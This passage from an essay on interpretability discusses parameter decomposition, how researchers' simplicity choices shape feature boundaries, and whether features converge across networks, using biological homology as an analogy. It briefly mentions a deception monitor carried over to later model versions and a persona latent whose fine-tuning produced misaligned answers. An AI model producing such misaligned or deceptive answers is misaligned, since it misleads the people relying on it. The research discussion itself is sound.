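Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. They tested the unneeded pieces at random strengths and at strengths chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and about 205 for each token. Many had roles that people could describe. One was for emoticons, and editing it made the model more likely to continue them with an "o". Pieces in the attention layers were usually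 spread over several heads.

Most importantly for the question of boundaries, the number of pieces in use did not depend much on how many the researchers allowed. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently. In their comparison, transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents when given larger dictionaries, and many of these were split versions of earlier ones.

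The decomposition is still approximate. With only the pieces it counts as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. The supposedly unneeded pieces can also matter a lot in certain combinations. When the researchers searched for the strengths of these pieces that most disrupted the model, its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320, where 0 means identical predictions.

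### Who decides what is simple?

Parameter decomposition doesn't always choose the division that a programmer would. Suppose the layer that follows our egg-and-cube layer has one neuron that reads colour and one that reads shape. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for the inputs to these two neurons, we can write the weights in two ways:

$$e_1u^\top+e_2v^\top=\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)(u+v)^\top+\tfrac12(e_1-e_2)(u-v)^\top$$

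The left side has one piece for colour and one for shape, and every picture needs both. The right side's pieces use the tilted axes. A picture of a red cube has a reading of zero along *u* − *v*, so it needs only the piece that reads *u* + *v*. Each of the other pictures also needs only one piece. Both sides add up to the same weights, so a method that selects for fewer pieces per input will choose the tilted axes, even though the network has separate neurons for colour and shape.

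The method's choice depends on the pictures. A patch of red with no shape would need one piece on the left side but both pieces on the right. If more than half of the pictures showed only a colour or only a shape, the method would prefer the division into colour and shape. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, which is reasonable for a language model but not for a network that needs colour and shape for every picture. A rule that seems only to limit the number of pieces used can change the boundaries between features, as the sparsity penalty in an SAE can.

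Researchers also have to decide what counts as simple. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found that some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was positive and the other when it was negative. To help separate such jobs, they added a penalty for pieces that the network needs often. They say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a piece is, and that other penalties might work better.

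Pieces that work together may belong to one larger component, and here the researchers' choice has a direct effect on the count. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces so as to make the description of the network as short as possible, with a setting, α, for how much they mind large components. For two pieces that the network needs equally often, merging them shortens the description if

$$\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

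where *k* is the number of components and *c* is how often the network needs one piece when it needs the other. With 10,000 components and α set to 1, the method favours merging two pieces if *c* is above about 13%. With α set to 20, *c* has to be above about 75%. Two pieces that the network needs together half the time would therefore be one component under the first setting and two under the second, with no change to the network.

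Purposes also affect how strictly the researchers test the pieces. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. Removing only the mechanisms whose noise is positive could change the output, even if none of them was doing anything useful for that input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think it would be a mistake to require that removing any combination of unneeded pieces leave the output unchanged. They suggest asking which combinations researchers are likely to remove or edit in practice.

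We rely on simplicity even to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network gets the two-pair task right except for one combination of objects. A program with that exception written into it matches the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that if we always chose the perfect match, the network could never misrepresent anything, because every error would be part of its program. To say that it wrongly treated two objects as the same, we have to prefer the simpler program without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well.

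A causal role therefore narrows down the candidates for a feature, but we need a further rule about mappings or simplicity to choose among those that remain. Some of these rules depend less on the observer than others. The next layer starts by multiplying activations by weights, and any combination of pieces in a parameter decomposition is a set of weights that the same network could have. But nothing in the network determines whether α should be 1 or 20. Researchers could still compare the two settings by editing the components each produces and checking which set better predicts the effects of those edits on new text.

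## When do two networks have the same feature?

If the boundaries between features lie in the network itself, we might expect other networks to have features with the same boundaries. But two networks can match for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with boundaries. Biologists have a similar problem with body parts, and distinguish parts that are the same from parts that only look or work alike.

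### Same part or look-alike?

A bat's wing, a mole's digging paw and a human arm do different jobs, but they contain corresponding bones in the same order. In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen called such parts homologues, which he defined as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He called parts that do the same job analogues. Owen thought homologous parts followed an ideal plan, which he called an archetype. Since Darwin, biologists have explained them by descent. Bats, moles and humans inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor.

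Similar parts can also evolve separately, which biologists call convergence. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, but the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had no such eye. The two eyes therefore differ in detail. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibres run behind the retina.

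Whether two parts are homologous can depend on how we describe them. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but not as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly.

Biologists usually have to infer descent from indirect signs. The zoologist Adolf Remane gave three main ones in 1952: two parts have the same position relative to their neighbours, they share unusual details, or a series of intermediate forms connects them.

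### What gives a part its identity?

Common descent explains why two animals have the same part, but not how each new animal develops that part rather than another. Experiments on insect wings partly answer this. A beetle's forewings are hard covers called elytra, and it flies with its thin hindwings. A fly has ordinary forewings, but its hindwings are halteres, small knobs that help it balance. The gene *Ultrabithorax* is active in the segment that carries the hindwings, and when mutations disable it in a fly, a second pair of flying wings grows in place of the halteres.

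In flies, losing *Ultrabithorax* turned the modified pair of wings into ordinary ones. In beetles, the modified pair is at the front, and silencing the gene turned the thin hindwings into elytra, the hardened front wings. Researchers had expected the elytra to become thin wings. *Flight or protection* (Elias-Neto, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) explains that the gene specifies the rear segment in both insects, whichever pair of wings has become specialised.

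Elias-Neto and colleagues also silenced *Ultrabithorax* in 35 young cockroaches. The hindwings grew harder and yellower, with veins like those of forewings, and the hind legs came to resemble the middle legs. In one insect, only the left side changed. Silencing a different gene, *apterous-A*, made the forewings soft and pale, but they kept their usual shape and veins. They were still recognisably forewings, so *apterous-A* affected their state, while *Ultrabithorax* affected which wing the insect built.

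In 2020 James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner proposed that characters get their identity from "character identity mechanisms". Each mechanism is a set of parts, such as genes that regulate one another, that work together closely enough for biologists to recognise the set in different species. The signals that start the mechanism and the structures it produces can change over evolution, but the arrangement of its parts persists.

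Other experiments fit the idea that changes can accumulate around a stable core. *A comparative genomic analysis of targets of Hox protein Ultrabithorax* reports that the Ultrabithorax proteins of bees, moths and beetles can all suppress wing growth in flies, although none of those insects has halteres. The study concludes that halteres probably evolved through changes in processes downstream of the *Ultrabithorax* gene or parallel to it.

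Two parts can share a gene without being the same part. The gene *eyeless* can produce extra eyes on a fly's legs. The mouse version also works in flies, but the eyes that grow are fly eyes. Biologists call such cases deep homology, because the gene is homologous even if the eyes are not. *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option* argues that biologists need experiments to show whether a new structure has reused a whole identity mechanism. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* adds that we have no reason to assume in advance that each body part has its own regulatory module.

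### The same part, built differently

A part can also stay the same while the process that builds it changes. The lens of a newt's eye forms in the embryo from the outer layer of the head. If an experimenter removes the lens from an adult, a new one grows from the edge of the iris. Two species of roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, make the vulva from corresponding cells but use different chemical signals to start the process. Biologists call this kind of evolutionary change developmental system drift.

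A feature doesn't have to form in the same way in two networks to be the same feature. The networks may learn it in a different order or with different attention heads. The four language models that Wang, Baker and colleagues compared developed similar structures, although different heads were responsible. A training history can help show that something is one feature within a network, but it is a poor test of whether another network has the same feature.

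### Inherited features and convergent ones

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so it can inherit features in something close to the biological sense. If two models that started from separate random weights end up with the same feature, they have converged on it, since neither has an ancestor that had the feature.

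Evidence of descent can be much better for fine-tuned models than in biology, because researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps and follow a feature from the parent model to its descendant. They can also check whether the feature keeps its position, meaning the parts of the network it reads from and writes to.

A matching feature in a model and a later version trained from it shows that the new training left the feature in place. This matters to a company that has built a monitor for deception in one model and needs to know whether it will work on the next version. But the match is weak evidence about where one feature ends and another begins, because if the original model happened to store two unrelated properties along one direction, later versions probably will as well.

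Convergence between networks is better evidence about a feature's boundaries, because the match needs an explanation. The division may exist in the world, or the networks may share training data or a design that favours it. The researchers may also have produced the match by analysing both networks with the same biased method.

We therefore have to count how many times a feature arose separately, not how many models have it. If researchers find a feature in ten models, and seven of those are fine-tuned versions of one parent that already had it, then the feature arose separately at most four times. Biologists make a similar correction when they compare related species.

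Some cases fall between inheritance and independent learning. A model trained on another model's answers inherits none of its weights but isn't independent of it. If two companies fine-tune the same parent model to refuse medical questions, both models may inherit the parent's way of refusing but learn separately to apply it to medicine.

### What does fine-tuning keep?

Researchers use crosscoders to follow latents across checkpoints and to compare a parent model with its fine-tuned descendant. A feature seems to be new if its latent's direction has almost no length in the parent, and lost if that direction has almost no length in the descendant.

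The sparsity penalty can distort this comparison. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when present, and its direction in the parent has a true length of *b*. The crosscoder chooses a length β that minimises

$$(b-\beta)^2+\lambda\beta.$$

The best choice is β = *b* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If *b* is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the crosscoder sets the length β to zero. The latent then appears new in the fine-tuned model, although training only strengthened a feature the parent already had. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that standard crosscoders make this mistake when they compare chat models with their parents.

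The persona latent that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied is a clearer example of a feature that fine-tuning kept. Its direction could already produce misaligned answers in the original model, so fine-tuning made an existing feature more active rather than creating a new one.

### From universality to Plato

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. They had found similar low-level features, such as curve detectors, in several image classifiers, including some trained on pictures of places and others on pictures of objects, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They compared the issue to biology, asking whether anyone would study anatomy in general if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. A biologist would call the similarity they described convergence, because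 the networks had no common ancestor.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, whether they learn from pictures or text. The networks have no common ancestor to explain their resemblance, so the hypothesis explains it by a common pattern that they all approximate, much like Owen's archetype.

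The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" came from comparing nearest neighbours. The paper gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, it found the ten others with the closest activations in the vision model, then did the same for the caption in the language model. If four of the ten are the same, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would have an overlap of about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The overlap tended to rise with the models' capability.

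### What exactly converges?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give higher scores when activations contain more numbers. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best pair, a deeper model is more likely to get a high score by chance.

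Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture. They took the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After correction, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. The paper applies this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one global measure, which compares the similarities among all the items, the correlation between score and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

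*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses two questions, because nearest neighbours are local and also ignore exact distances. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances too. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items in each model, then counts how many links two models share. This measure also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour scores was 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

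The scores dropped when You and colleagues also required the distances to agree. At a setting where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight by about 60%, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained. Stricter settings also flattened the scores' rise with capability, which is more important than the drop itself because any such requirement lowers the scores.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both studies. They found that about 88% of the links two models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected global measure still trended in the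 original direction. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

The measured overlap between models also depends on the size of the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models falls as researchers add more pictures. The models agree fairly well on broad categories but less well on the order of items within one. Shi, Han and colleagues reply that adding pictures makes the test harder, because the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand pictures but the closest 0.001% of a million. When they increased the number of neighbours along with the number of pictures, the overlap stayed fairly stable.

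The captions can also hide agreement between models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a language model's activation reflects both the scene and the wording of one caption. A model that is sensitive to wording may therefore seem to match vision models poorly, even if it represents the scene the same way.

All these measures have a more basic limit when used to decide what makes something one feature. They compare arrangements of inputs, and rotating a layer's axes changes neither the distances between inputs nor which inputs are neighbours. In our layer for coloured eggs and cubes, the four objects form a square. If a second network has the same square, the two match perfectly, whether we describe the square with colour and shape or with the tilted axes. The measures could distinguish a network that gave each kind of object its own perpendicular direction,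 because all four objects would then be equally far apart. But finding the same square in both networks would not show which features either network has.

### Matching the features themselves

A more direct approach is to compare dictionaries. Training a separate SAE on each network makes matches hard to find, because even SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds learn partly different latents. If SAEs for two different networks learn different latents, the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

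Researchers can compare features across networks by training a single dictionary for all of them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives each network its own encoder, which converts an activation into a shared list of latents, and its own decoder. The decoders are trained to rebuild the activations of every network from the list produced by any one network's encoder. A latent is useful in this scheme if it corresponds to something in every network.

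*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. An adapter translates each model's activations into a common space, and one SAE represents each translated activation with 32 of its 32,768 latents. The researchers trained the SAE on activations from four models, without labels showing which model each came from. They then gave two models the same text and divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The result was between 0.59 and 0.61, which means the two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The figures were about the same for OLMo, a language model that the SAE was not trained on. In all the models shown, the same latent responded to numbers, and another responded to nationalities.

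This is much more agreement than chance would produce. It shows that the models share a good deal of information and that adapters can align it. It is weaker evidence that the models divide the information in the same way, because a single SAE determined the division for all of them.

Joint dictionaries can also create false matches. Suppose network A represents only colour, network B represents only shape, and 95% of the pictures show red cubes or blue eggs. Colour and shape then have a correlation of 0.9, so A's colour reading predicts 81% of the variation in B's shape reading. A shared latent could represent both readings fairly well, even though the networks have no feature in common.

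*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts latents into a shared dictionary and a private one for each model, which is meant to hold whatever the other models lack. This reduces the pressure to match every latent across models, but a correlation in the data could still put A's colour feature and B's shape feature into the shared dictionary.

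A better check would copy the experiment that put *Ultrabithorax* from bees into flies. Researchers could translate A's "red" direction into B's activations and add it. If only B's answers about colour change, the two directions do the same job. If B starts to call eggs cubes, either the match was false or the translation was poor, so success would be more informative than failure.

### Do networks agree because we trained them alike?

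Even when two networks do share a feature, the match may reflect people more than the world. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. Most of the networks also have similar designs and training methods. Two networks might therefore share a feature for dogs because people photograph and discuss dogs as a group, whether or not that is the best way to divide up animals.

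Defenders of convergence can reply that broader data should remove such biases. A network that learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as holiday photographs would depend less on any one group's interests.

This reply works for biases that differ between sources. Suppose one collection of pictures shows mostly red cubes and blue eggs, so that colour and shape have a correlation of 0.9, and another shows mostly blue cubes and red eggs, with a correlation of −0.9. Combining them in equal numbers removes the correlation. But if both collections have a correlation of 0.9, so does the combined one, however large it is. Broader data can therefore remove habits specific to photographers or doctors, but not a habit shared by everyone who collects data. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to record what interested them.

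The agreement between networks could reflect both the human point of view and the structure of the world, though critics sometimes attribute it only to the first. People may group dogs together because dogs resemble one another in many ways that would matter to any observer. Current evidence can't separate these explanations, since nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from human text and photographs. Some of the vision models also learned from captions, which makes their agreement with language models less surprising.

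A cleaner test would use simulated worlds. Researchers could build two worlds whose objects vary according to different known causes, write two rules for choosing which scenes to record, and train networks on all four combinations. If the world determines the features, networks from the same world should match even when they were trained under different rules. If the choice of scenes determines them, networks trained under the same rule should match more closely, even across worlds. The scenes would have to overlap enough that every network could learn each cause.

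Researchers should also vary the networks. Shi, Han and colleagues list the amount of data, the type of model, the objective and the training procedure as separate influences on what two networks share. In one of their simple models, networks with different objectives had the same ordering of distances, but the distances themselves differed. In another, whether the distances matched at all depended on the training procedure. Several of the predictions failed on networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions, so the theory can't yet be relied on for large models.

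Chess programs offer a partial test of where shared features come from, without the need to build an artificial world. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so human games can't explain its features. If programs with very different designs were trained separately through self-play and still shared features, the most likely source would be the game. People invented chess, but they didn't choose which positions the programs studied.

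### Features as evolutionary characters

Carrie Figdor's *Individuating Cognitive Characters* is the closest philosophical precedent for treating network features as biological characters. Figdor argues that psychologists usually define mental abilities by their human versions, so that other animals can have them only partly or not at all. She recommends defining them the way biologists define the canine tooth. A narwhal's tusk is a canine because of its position in the jaw and how it develops, although it looks nothing like a human tooth.

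One of Figdor's examples is stereopsis, the ability to work out depth by comparing the views from two eyes. Praying mantises have a form of it that relies on movement. Researchers who studied them proposed a new definition, which requires different lines of sight to the same place but not necessarily two eyes. Mantis shrimps, for instance, get several lines of sight from a single eye. Some psychologists object that true stereopsis includes an experience of depth. Figdor replies that such an experience may be part of human stereopsis without being part of the character.

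Figdor treats scrub jays similarly. These birds hide wax worms, which they prefer but which spoil, and peanuts, which keep. They go back for the worms after a short delay and for the peanuts after a long one, so they remember what they hid, where and when. That met the original definition of episodic memory. A later definition also required a conscious sense of reliving one's own past, so the jays' ability no longer qualified. Figdor favours definitions that leave it to evidence whether an ability is unique to humans.

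Figdor's argument is about evolved minds, and extending it to networks is a further step. If we take that step, we should define a feature by comparing networks, without treating a human concept or the first network we studied as the standard. This is difficult for induction, for example, because defining it by attention heads excludes any network without them, while defining it only as continuing a repeated phrase includes too many unrelated mechanisms. Figdor thinks purely functional definitions are of little use in research and that definitions should include some structure. We might therefore say that a network has induction only if one component records which token came before each token and another uses that record, whatever the components are made of.

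Figdor also insists that we must define a character before asking whether two species share it or inherited it. Likewise, a match between two networks doesn't by itself show that the thing matched is a single feature. Both networks may have a latent for red cubes because the same kind of SAE combined red and cube into one latent in each.

Comparing networks can still lead us to revise what we count as one feature. If some fine-tuned versions of our network can no longer tell red from blue but still recognise cubes, while others lose shape and keep colour, we have reason to split the latent into separate colour and shape features. If every version loses both abilities or neither, the case for a single feature is stronger, provided that the versions had different kinds of further training. Biologists also compare related organisms to find out which traits can vary independently.

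### Does any part of a network act as an identity mechanism?

In an animal, an identity mechanism helps each new embryo build the right part. A fine-tuned model doesn't need one, because copying the weights copies the feature. A separately trained model has to build its features again, but researchers pass on the data, design and objective from one training run to the next. The causes of a recurring feature may therefore lie mostly outside the network.

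The persona latent seems similar to the gene *Ultrabithorax* in that one direction changes many aspects of a model's behaviour together. However, adding the persona direction changes what a finished network does, whereas *Ultrabithorax* determines which structure an insect builds. In that respect the direction is more like adrenaline, which affects the heart, lungs and muscles at once but doesn't build any of them.

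The induction circuit is a better candidate for an identity mechanism. Its parts cooperate in a recognisable arrangement, and different heads can fill the roles in different training runs. Researchers could test it by disabling the relevant heads early in training. If other heads formed the same two-step arrangement, it would persist through a change in its parts, as an identity mechanism does. That result would not be enough, however, because the repeated phrases in the training text might simply cause any suitable heads to learn the same thing. The evidence for the gene *Ultrabithorax* is stronger, because silencing it turned one kind of wing into another. The equivalent in a network would be a small internal change, early in training, that made heads developing towards one known role take on another while the training text stayed the same.
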